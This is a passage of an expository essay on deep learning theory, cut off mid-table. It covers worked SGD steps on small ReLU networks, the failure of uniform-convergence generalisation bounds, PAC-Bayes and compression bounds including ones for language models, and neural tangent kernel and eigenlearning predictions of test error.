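# Why we cannot yet explain how a small ReLU network trained by gradient descent generalises, and what that means for large models

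## What would it take to explain how a small network generalises?

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a computer runs the formula on examples with known answers, measures the error in each output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the outputs match the known answers. The network also tends to give right, or nearly right, answers for inputs it was not trained on, which researchers call generalisation.

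One of the simplest networks that generalises has a single layer of "hidden" units between input and output. Each unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, which makes it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The whole network can be written in one line of algebra. But except in restricted cases, nobody can derive from that line, the starting weights, the examples and the training rule that the trained network will be right on new inputs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is on its way, but it also calls present understanding primitive, since practitioners found most of their training methods by trial and error.

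### One step of training, by hand

A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, m, with ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightnesses of d pixels. Unit i multiplies them by its own d weights wᵢ, adds the products up, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies the ReLU. The output weight aᵢ sets how much the unit contributes to the answer, and with which sign. (Some authors add a constant to the output, and "weights" usually covers the biases as well.)

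A common measure of error on an example x with right answer y is the squared loss, L = ½(f(x) − y)². Training error is the average loss, or the share of wrong answers, over the training examples. Test error is the same quantity on new examples from the same source. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to every weight, and updates each weight θ by the rule θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where η is the learning rate.

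In this example, the network has two units and takes a single number as input. Unit 1 has w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, a₁ = 1, and unit 2 has w₂ = −1, b₂ = 1, a₂ = 2. The training example is x = 2, y = 3. Unit 1 computes 2 + 0 = 2 and outputs 2. Unit 2 computes −2 + 1 = −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The network's output is 1·2 + 2·0 = 2, so the error e = f(x) − y is −1 and the loss is ½.

For a unit with positive input, the gradient for aᵢ is e times the unit's output, the gradient for wᵢ is e·aᵢ·x, and the gradient for bᵢ is e·aᵢ. Unit 1 has gradients −2, −2 and −1. Unit 2 is on the flat part of the ReLU, so its output and gradients are all zero and its parameters do not change. With η = 0.1, the step gives a₁ = 1.2, w₁ = 1.2 and b₁ = 0.1, and the answer at x = 2 becomes 1.2 × (2.4 + 0.1) = 3. One step happens to be enough with these numbers.

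The step also changed the network's output at inputs that are not in the training set. At x = 0 the output rose from 2 to 2.12, and at x = 3 it rose from 3 to 4.44. Whatever a network does on new inputs is a side effect of steps that reduce its error on the training set.

### Many weights for one function, many functions for one training set

Different weights can give exactly the same function. Swapping two hidden units, each with its own weights, only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any c > 0, multiplying a unit's input weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ by c and dividing its output weight aᵢ by c also leaves the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these and other weight symmetries. For a network of 100 distinct units, reordering alone gives about 10¹⁵⁸ copies, and rescaling turns each copy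 into a continuous family.

Ramakrishnan (2026) proved in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* that these two operations account for every equivalent setting on a dense set of weights, meaning that any setting has a member of this set arbitrarily close to it. Apart from such immediate redundancies, there is only one other family, which comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. In Ramakrishnan's three-unit example, reversing the sign of every unit's input weights and bias changes the function only by a constant, which adjusting the output constant can cancel.

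Rescaling leaves the function unchanged but alters what training does next. If we double w₁ and b₁ and halve a₁ in the two-unit network before the gradient step, it still gives the same output for every input. But the same step on the same example now leads to w₁ = 2.1, b₁ = 0.05 and a₁ = 0.9, and the output at x = 2 is 3.825, compared with 3 for the original network after its step. A derivation of what training produces therefore has to begin from the starting weights, because the starting function does not determine the result.

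In the other direction, many functions fit the same data. Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). A single unit, ReLU(x), passes through all three. So does

ReLU(x) + k[ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 2)]

for any number k, because the bracket is zero everywhere except between 1 and 2. At x = 1.5 the network's answer is 1.5 if k = 0 and 51.5 if k = 100. Both networks interpolate, that is, they fit every training example to within numerical precision.

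Larger networks have much more of this freedom. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it needs about 103,000 parameters. A network is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit any labels on its training inputs. In practice, SGD does fit even random labels.

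The training data, then, do not determine the function, yet training usually finds a good one. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer and increasing numbers of units on CIFAR-10. Test error kept falling well past the size at which the network could fit the whole training set, even though each added unit makes more bad functions available. "Good" here can just mean much better than guessing. A 512-unit network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments classified every training image correctly and about half the test images, whereas guessing would get a tenth right.

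Training can also be made to produce a network that generalises badly. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained a small ReLU network to separate two clusters of 50 points each. From random starting weights, SGD drew a boundary with nearly the widest possible margin. They then trained the network first on random labels and then on the true ones. It again classified all 100 points correctly, but the boundary stayed contorted and ran close to the points. The same happened with ResNet18, a much larger image network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was 100% from either start, but test accuracy was 84.8% from random weights and 56.0% from weights first trained on random labels.

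Nobody would choose such a start, and any two of three standard techniques made the final accuracy independent of it. The three were altered copies of the images, a penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that such techniques matter more than researchers had thought. They may be right, but we still need to explain the 84.8%, which plain SGD reached without any of them.

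### Two things that "explain" can mean

An account of training starts from the architecture, starting weights, data and update rule, and derives which function training will produce and why that function is right on new inputs. An account of the trained network explains how one finished set of weights computes accurate answers. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra describes this as the difference between how a model works and why it works that way.

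We can have one without the other. The network with the adjustable k is easy to interpret once trained: its graph bends at 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the weights give the slope of each piece. But this doesn't explain why SGD would end at k = 0 rather than k = 100. Conversely, in the lazy regime, the weights barely move during training, and theory can, as Simon and colleagues describe, predict the final function and its expected test error from the architecture and the data without assigning a meaning to any hidden unit.

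Confusing the two leads to mistakes, because an accurate description of the finished network can pick out something that does not help it generalise. For example, some units in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. This does not show that the network needs them. Saphra reports that performance improved when researchers prevented such units from forming during training. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she grants that the final weights can support simple claims, such as which inputs activate a given unit, without a history of training.

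Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that how a network learns is easier to understand than what it has learned. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students understand those lines, but the millions of trained weights are much harder to understand. They are right about the code, but understanding it falls well short of explaining training, because we can know exactly how each update is computed without knowing what a hundred thousand updates will produce together.

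### What a full account of training must do

1. It starts only from what exists before training: the architecture, the rule for drawing the starting weights, the data, the loss, the learning rate and the batch size. If it assumes something about the trained weights, that assumption needs a derivation of its own.
2. It predicts the function that training produces, or enough about it to fix the test error, without running the training.
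3. It covers failures too. Given Liu and colleagues' spoiled start, it should predict something close to 56%.
4. It holds for ordinary training and ordinary data: finite width, the learning rates people use, a fixed training set that SGD goes through many times, and inputs such as photographs.

No existing theory meets all four requirements. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, observed that theorists understood the networks gradient descent reaches very early and very late in training, but not those in between, where practice seems to lie. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still describes the field as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each capturing a real mechanism under its own assumptions.

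Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and anyone can record every weight and gradient. But a complete log of a training run covers only that run. To learn from logs what would have happened with twice the units or a different thousand examples, we would have to run those cases too. Test error also depends on inputs that aren't in the log, so predicting it requires a description of where the data come from, and nobody has a simple one for photographs.

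The units' updates also depend on one another. The error e in every gradient includes the output of every active unit, so we can't work out any unit's path on its own. Each unit is either on or off for each example, so 100 units and 100 examples give 10,000 on/off states, and the equations of motion change whenever one of them flips.

Small differences at the start can also grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly disturbed one copy, and trained both on identical batches in the same order. Early in training, disturbing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between their final weights. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Wider and shallower networks were less sensitive, but never fully stable near the start.

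This would defeat a theory that had to predict each weight. The second requirement is weaker, because networks that end up with different weights can still have much the same test error. Simon and colleagues therefore aim to predict aggregate quantities, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this comparison holds for brains, because brain cells, unlike gas molecules, are not interchangeable. They also expect that whatever a system has learned from a complicated world will be hard to compress. Their objection applies more strongly to accounts of the trained network, which have to deal with what it has learned, than to predictions of a single error rate.

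### A setting in which the right answer is known

Theorists often make the problem tractable by choosing the data themselves. In the teacher setting, a known function, usually a small network with fixed weights, generates the labels, and a second network, the student, trains on them. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), Goldt, Advani and colleagues draw each input from a Gaussian distribution, label it with the noisy output of a teacher with M hidden units, and train a student with K ≥ M hidden units. Test error is then half the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, which theorists can calculate exactly. They call the student overparameterised when K exceeds M, which is a milder condition than being able to fit arbitrary labels.

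In this setting, the test error depends on the first-layer weights only through overlaps, which measure how closely each student unit's weights align with each teacher unit's and with those of the other student units. With 784 inputs and four units in each network, this means tracking 26 changing overlaps instead of 3,136 weights. Goldt and colleagues proved that, as the number of inputs grows, these overlaps follow a closed set of differential equations. For smooth S-shaped units, the predicted error curve closely matches a single run of SGD. With the output weights held fixed, the error first plateaus for a long time while every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally, then drops sharply once each student unit aligns with one teacher unit.

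Of the four requirements, this result nearly meets prediction but doesn't meet ordinary conditions. The inputs are pure noise. SGD uses each example only once, so there is no fixed training set to interpolate, and the problem that many functions fit the same points doesn't arise. The proof also assumes units with bounded output and no corners, which excludes the ReLU. For ReLU students, Goldt and colleagues had to rely on experiments, in which SGD from small random weights failed to find better solutions that existed.

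Gradient descent can also fail when a teacher network generates the labels. *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes experiments by Safran and Shamir in which gradient descent was likely to get stuck at an inferior solution even though the student had exactly as many units as the teacher. Yehudai and Shamir later proved that, for some input distributions and some types of unit, gradient descent can fail even when the student and teacher have one unit each.

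## Why do the usual guarantees about test error fail?

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of prediction from examples, offers guarantees about new data using only the training set. A generalisation bound is a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set, test error is at most training error plus some number. If that number exceeds 1, the bound is true but uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1, and theorists call it vacuous. The classical bounds are vacuous by a wide margin for neural networks trained in the ordinary way.

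### From one function to all of them

If a single function is fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely its test error is to exceed its training error on n independent examples by more than ε. The probability is at most exp(−2nε²), which is about 1 in 22,000 for 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01.

A trained network is not fixed in advance. Training picked it because it fits these particular examples, so its training error could be flattering. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, which means proving that training and test error are close for every function in a class H at once. If H contains everything that training could return, it no longer matters which one training picks. For a finite class, the chance that at least one function breaks the guarantee is at most |H| times the chance for a single function. Setting |H|·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving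 for ε gives

test error ≤ training error + √((log|H| + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

The 512-unit ReLU network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 1,209,866 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2 to the power 38.7 million such networks, and log|H| is about 26.8 million. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, the square root is 16.4. Even with one bit per parameter, it would be 2.9. At 32 bits, the bound drops below 1 only with more than 13 million images.

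The formula does work for tiny networks. The two-unit network from the previous section has six parameters, and if we used it as a classifier, about 6,900 examples would guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

For infinite classes, the VC dimension plays a similar role to log|H|. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of two labels. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gives an upper limit of 26 million on the VC dimension of a ReLU network with 600 hidden units, trained on 55,000 images. The true value could be lower, but a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. On 28-by-28-pixel images, a network with only 72 hidden units already has more than 55,000 parameters, so these bounds typically guarantee nothing about its test error.

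### The same network with random labels

Counting parameters might overstate a network's complexity. Perhaps SGD only reaches a small, simple part of the function class, and a better measure of complexity would reflect that. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 blog post, recalls "cautious optimism" about this idea in early 2016.

Later that year Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by changing only the data. On CIFAR-10 they trained networks like the one above, with one or three hidden layers, and two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a large convolutional network called Inception V3. They ran the CIFAR-10 experiments with the true labels, with some or all labels replaced by random ones, with the pixels shuffled the same way in every image, with the pixels shuffled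 differently in each image, and with pure noise instead of images. They used the same learning-rate schedule throughout.

The networks fitted all of it. These are the results without any regularisation, the general name for techniques meant to discourage overfitting:

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512-unit ReLU network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.5% |
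| 512-unit ReLU network, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.3% | 10.6% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. With only some of the labels corrupted, the CIFAR-10 networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels.

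A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training method has the same value for both small Inception runs, because these were identical in the two runs. To hold for the run with random labels, the bound must allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points, which makes it useless for the run with true labels, where the gap was 14. Bounds based on VC dimension fail for this reason. So do those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels and is therefore close to its maximum here. Uniform stability also fails, because it measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case, whatever the labels are. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states that the networks do not have a simple model class even in the "effective" sense of what training can reach.

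Regularisation does not rescue the argument. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, and on ImageNet the full set of techniques raised it from 59.8% to 77.8%. These are real gains, but most of the accuracy was there without them. And with two of the techniques switched on, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. (One network, AlexNet, did fail to fit random labels once large weights carried a penalty.)

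### Bounds computed from the trained weights

There was an obvious way out. A bound can depend on the weights that training actually produced, and those may differ between true and random labels. Most of the bounds that followed combine two measurements. One is the margin γ, the amount by which the network's output for the right class exceeds its highest output for any wrong class. The other is the size of the weights, often the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Roughly, if the margins are large and the layers stretch little, slightly disturbing the weights cannot change the answers, so the network is simpler than its parameter count suggests. Up to constants and logarithms, one such bound on the gap is

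(B·ℓ·√m / (γ·√n)) × ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_ℓ‖ × (distance moved),

where B is the length of the longest input, ℓ the number of layers and m the number of units in each. The last factor measures how far training moved the weights from their starting values, relative to their size.

These bounds can grow as data are added, despite the √n in their denominators. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained five-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using SGD with one example per step, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. But the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples to fit, and the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. The bounds therefore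 rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third and makes the bounds more than six times larger.

The bounds behaved better with larger batches. Still, a bound that rises with more data while the test error falls is worse than one that is only numerically loose, because it is tracking something other than the error. Even the crude parameter-counting bounds improve with more data. A bound that is a thousand times too high might still contain the right explanation if it falls in step with the test error.

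### Flipping the memorised noise

Better norms might fix the trend, so Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether uniform convergence itself could be the problem. They proved that it can be, using an example simple enough to work through by hand.

Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label y = ±1, and D noise coordinates drawn from a Gaussian distribution, where D is much larger than the number of training examples, n. The classifier is linear and starts with all weights at zero. One pass of gradient descent adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The resulting weights have a signal part, which points in the correct direction, and a noise part, which is the sum of the n training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

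An input's score is the classifier's output times the right label, so a positive score means a correct answer. With the scaling in the paper, the signal contributes 4 to every score. A new input's noise is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights, so its contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), or 0.32 if D is 10,000 times n. The score is therefore close to 4, and the classifier is almost always right. A training input's own noise is one of the terms in the weights, which adds about 32 to the score and brings it to about 36. If the sign of that input's noise coordinates is reversed, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong.

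Let S be the training set and S′ the same set with all its noise reversed. The classifier trained on S has almost no test error, yet it misclassifies every example in S′. The following proof shows why this makes uniform convergence fail.

1. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely a draw as S. Nobody could pick it out as a freak.
2. A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of possible training sets, say a quarter. Set those aside. To give the bound its best chance, shrink H to the classifiers that training returns on the sets that remain.
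3. Draw S at random. The chance that S is among the sets put aside is at most ¼, and so is the chance that S′ is. The chance that the classifier trained on S has noticeable test error, or gets anything in S′ right, is tiny. These chances add up to less than 1, so there must be some S for which none of these things happens.
4. For that S, the classifier belongs to H and S′ is a set the bound has to cover. The classifier's test error is at most some small ε and its error on S′ is 1. The bound can't be smaller than 1 − ε.

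A uniform bound has a single list of exceptions for the whole class, so we can't avoid this problem by setting aside different bad sets for different classifiers. Choosing a better norm doesn't help either, because step 2 has already removed every function that training would not return.

The result is consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about whether a problem is learnable at all, whereas the question here is why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

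For a ReLU network, Nagarajan and Kolter did the equivalent by experiment. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The new set has the same distribution as the old one, but the network got every point in it wrong. Plots show that the decision boundary bulges out around each training point far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere. A fresh random point rarely lands in such a bulge, so test error stays low. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities near the training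 data.

The argument applies only to training without explicit regularisation. It relies on a case where error is high on S′ and low on new data, whereas a useful guarantee only has to rule out the reverse. The proof therefore covers only two-sided bounds, which control the difference in both directions. This restriction matters less than it seems, because existing techniques either are two-sided or, like the PAC-Bayes bounds described next, give nearly vacuous results in the same examples.

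### Bounds that are not vacuous

The finite-class bound treats all functions alike, which makes it looser than necessary. Before seeing the data, we can give each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and allot it δ·P(h) of the total failure probability δ. The same derivation then gives the same formula with log(1/P(h)) in place of log|H|. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that equal weights give the old bound again. If the weights are unequal, H can be as large as we like, and the bound depends on which function training returned.

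A natural choice is to make P(h) decrease with the length of the shortest description of h. The number of examples needed then depends on the description length of the trained model, a result that *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents as a formal version of Occam's razor. For the formula to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 from 50,000 images, the network must fit into only about 180 bytes.

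PAC-Bayes bounds reduce the complexity term by describing a probability distribution Q over networks instead of a single network. They replace log(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which is small if Q is broad and close to where P is concentrated. Dziugaite and Roy trained ReLU networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then added random noise to every weight and adjusted the noise to minimise the bound. They centred P on the random starting weights. For the 600-unit network the divergence was 5,144, whereas the corresponding term in the finite-class formula would be about 10 million for its 471,000 parameters at 32 bits each. The bound on test error was 16.1%, and the noisy network's actual error was about 3.4%. With random labels the divergence was 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

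So this bound, unlike the classical ones, distinguishes learning from memorising. But it applies to the noisy network, not the one that SGD produced, which may be how it avoids the flipped-noise problem. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that adding noise to a network or compressing it removes the small irregularities that make uniform convergence fail. In their linear example, deleting the noise part of the weights leaves a classifier with an excellent bound, but that bound cannot be transferred to the original classifier.

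*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues from results like these that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. Wilson recommends allowing any function but having a soft preference for simple ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 whose training loss includes a penalty that increases with the power of x. It fits a straight line when the data points lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise. This behaviour is not puzzling, and it is much like that of the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. For the formal argument, Wilson uses compressed file size as the description length and cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters.

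*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) later extended compression bounds to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of one), by treating each document as one example. For GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model trained normally, the bound on the loss was 70.8 bits per token, while uniform guessing gives a loss of only 15.6. Training a version restricted to a small set of adjustable numbers lowered the bound to 12.1, but that version often wrote ungrammatical text.

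Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token, rather than each document, as an example. This gave them so many more examples that rounding the weights to between two and four bits compressed the model enough for non-vacuous bounds, even for LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that writes good text. The guarantee is narrower, though, because it covers only fresh draws of the next token after contexts that were in the training data.

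Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token-level bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. In a typical case, they bound the generalisation gap at 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and a bound on the test loss would be vacuous at 11. Their bound improves as models grow. It is this tight partly because their models have only about one parameter for every 20 training tokens, so the original puzzle of having more parameters than data hardly arises.

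### Does a short description explain the training?

A held-out test set certifies a network's error much better than any of these bounds. With 10,000 test images, Dziugaite and Roy could bound the error of their original networks to within half a percentage point of the measured value. The reason to want theoretical bounds must therefore be that they explain generalisation. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) makes this claim in its title.

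These bounds explain why a network that fits its training data and has a short description will probably be right on new inputs, but not why SGD finds such a network. Wilson's recipe for computing one is to train the network with any optimiser, measure its training error and file size, and put both into the formula. The bound would be the same if someone had found the same weights by luck. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which extends the method to models trained by trial and reward, likewise points out that the theory puts no constraint on how one selects the function.

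In the three-point example from the previous section, ReLU(x) has a shorter description than the version with a spike of height 50, so it gets a better bound. But we still have to run SGD to find out which of the two it returns. Similarly, a valid bound for Liu and colleagues' spoiled ResNet18 must be at least 44%, but we could only compute it after the spoiled training was over. A full account of training must predict the result from what exists beforehand, which a compression bound does not do.

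*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) also criticises the 2022 bounds in particular. Their complexity term stays almost flat as the training set grows, so it does not capture how the problem changes with more data. The bounds also tolerate a sizeable training error in the compressed network, although the original network has almost none. Their tightness may therefore reflect the compression scheme more than the network.

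The people who prove these bounds mostly concede that the bounds don't explain why training favours simple solutions. Finzi and colleagues write that their argument about information in the weights "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to prefer compressible solutions more strongly. He suggests that such solutions take up more of weight space, but that claim needs its own evidence. He is right that fitting noise and generalising well are compatible. But in his polynomial example, the preference for simple functions comes from a penalty added to the loss. Plain SGD on a ReLU network has no such penalty, so we still need to explain where its preference comes from.

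The bounds make that question more precise. An account of how the 600-unit network trains would have to explain why SGD ends at weights with a divergence of around 5,000 with true labels and around 200,000 with random ones. It would have to derive this from the starting weights, the images and the update rule.

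## What do infinitely wide networks explain, and what do they leave out?

The bounds in the previous section take the trained weights as given. For networks with very many hidden units, theorists can derive the trained function from the starting weights and the data, and can often predict its test error, by letting the number of units go to infinity. The result depends on how they scale the output as the network widens, because this scaling determines whether the hidden units learn anything.

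### A network that is linear in its weights

If the weights move only a little during training, we can replace the network with its first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the derivatives of the output at x with respect to each weight. The expansion is linear in θ but not in x, because the derivatives depend nonlinearly on x. Training it is linear regression on fixed features, one per weight.

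Consider one gradient step on the squared loss, summed over n examples. The weights move by −η Σⱼ eⱼ∇f(xⱼ; θ₀), where eⱼ is the error on example j. The output at any input x therefore changes by

Δf(x) = −η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) eⱼ, with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a correction at x′ also shifts the output at x. In the two-unit network from the first section, the derivatives for a₁, w₁ and b₁ are 2, 2 and 1 at x = 2, and 3, 3 and 1 at x = 3. Unit 2 is off at both inputs, so K(3, 2) = 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. With an error of −1 and η = 0.1, the expansion predicts that the output at x = 3 rises from 3 to 4.3. It actually rose to 4.44, because a₁ and w₁ grew by a fifth during the step and the features changed with them.

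If K stays fixed and the steps are small, the rest is algebra. The list of training errors shrinks as e(t) = exp(−tK) e(0), where K now stands for the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs. For a network whose output starts at zero, the final function is

f(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and y lists the labels. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method. Of all the weights that fit the data in the linear model, gradient descent reaches those closest to θ₀, because every step is a combination of the training examples' features. So in this regime we know which of the many interpolating functions training will return.

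In real networks the kernel changes during training, as it did in the example. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that with suitable scaling this change vanishes in the limit of infinite width. The kernel at random starting weights also converges to a fixed function, which depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the spread of the starting weights. Their proof that the kernel stays constant during training assumes smooth units, which excludes the ReLU, although they doubt that the assumption is essential.

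### What the kernel's eigenvalues predict

A function φ is an eigenfunction of the kernel K, with eigenvalue λ, if averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over the inputs x′ gives λφ(x). If we write the target as a sum of eigenfunctions, the error in each component shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the others. By t = 5, a component with eigenvalue 1 has lost more than 99% of its error, and one with eigenvalue 0.01 has lost about 5%.

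The same eigenvalues determine how much a limited training set can teach. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give each eigenfunction a "learnability" Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), which is the average share of that component that kernel regression recovers. The constant κ takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to n, the number of training examples. For labels without noise, the predicted test error is

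n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the coefficient of eigenfunction i in the target.

Suppose a kernel has 100 eigenfunctions, ten with eigenvalue 9 and ninety with eigenvalue 1/9, and we train on 18 examples. Then κ = 1, because this gives learnabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to the number of examples (10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1 = 18). The factor in front is 18/(18 − 9) = 2. If the target is one of the ten strong eigenfunctions, the predicted test error is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. If it is one of the ninety weak ones, the predicted error is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

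When kernel regression fits its data perfectly, the learnabilities provably add up to n, so a kernel can do well on some targets only by doing badly on others. The error formula is an estimate, because its derivation replaces the kernel's features with Gaussian ones. Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on synthetic targets and on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the measured errors were close to the formula's predictions. In one of these experiments, the predictions remained close when the researchers narrowed the layers to 20 units.

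Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan had earlier derived a consistent formula in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), and used it to explain why some tasks need more data. The kernel of a two-layer network has very similar eigenvalues for images of 0s and 1s and for images of 8s and 9s. But the function that separates 0s from 1s lies more in the top eigenfunctions, so kernel regression learns it from fewer examples.

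These predictions can also track test error where norm-based bounds do not. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed tangent kernels from residual networks, which are image networks whose layers add their output to their input. As the number of training examples n increased, the norm of the regression weights grew faster than √n, so bounds based on that norm rose while test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same fault in bounds for ordinary networks. A classical estimate that uses only the training error and the eigenvalues of the training-set kernel tracked test error accurately over a wide range of training-set sizes.

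Finding the eigenfunctions usually means computing with a large table of kernel values. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) showed how to avoid this for images. If the data are close enough to Gaussian, the eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the data's principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the images vary. Each eigenvalue is the product of the variances along the directions involved, times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. Low-degree polynomials in high-variance directions therefore have the largest eigenvalues. They used the covariance of the pixels and a polynomial breakdown of the labels to predict test error on three image collections, including ImageNet. The approximation was worse on MNIST and on tabular data, which are less Gaussian.

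This nearly meets the requirement of predicting test error on ordinary data without running the training, but the error it predicts is that of kernel regression. For ReLU networks whose features change, Karkada and colleagues could predict only the order in which the networks learn different polynomials. Training time grew as 1/√λ, whereas a fixed kernel would give 1/λ.

### How the output scale decides what the units learn

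The following table gives rough sizes for a network with N hidden units and random starting weights of order one. The network's output is Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) times a scale factor, and the table covers two choices of that factor, 1/√N and 1/N.

| Quantity | Factor 1/√N | Factor 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 1 | 1/√N |
| Gradient for one weight | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Learning rate needed | 1 | N |
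| Movement of one weight | 1/√N | 1 |
| Change in output from all units | N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1 | N × 1/N × 1 = 1 |

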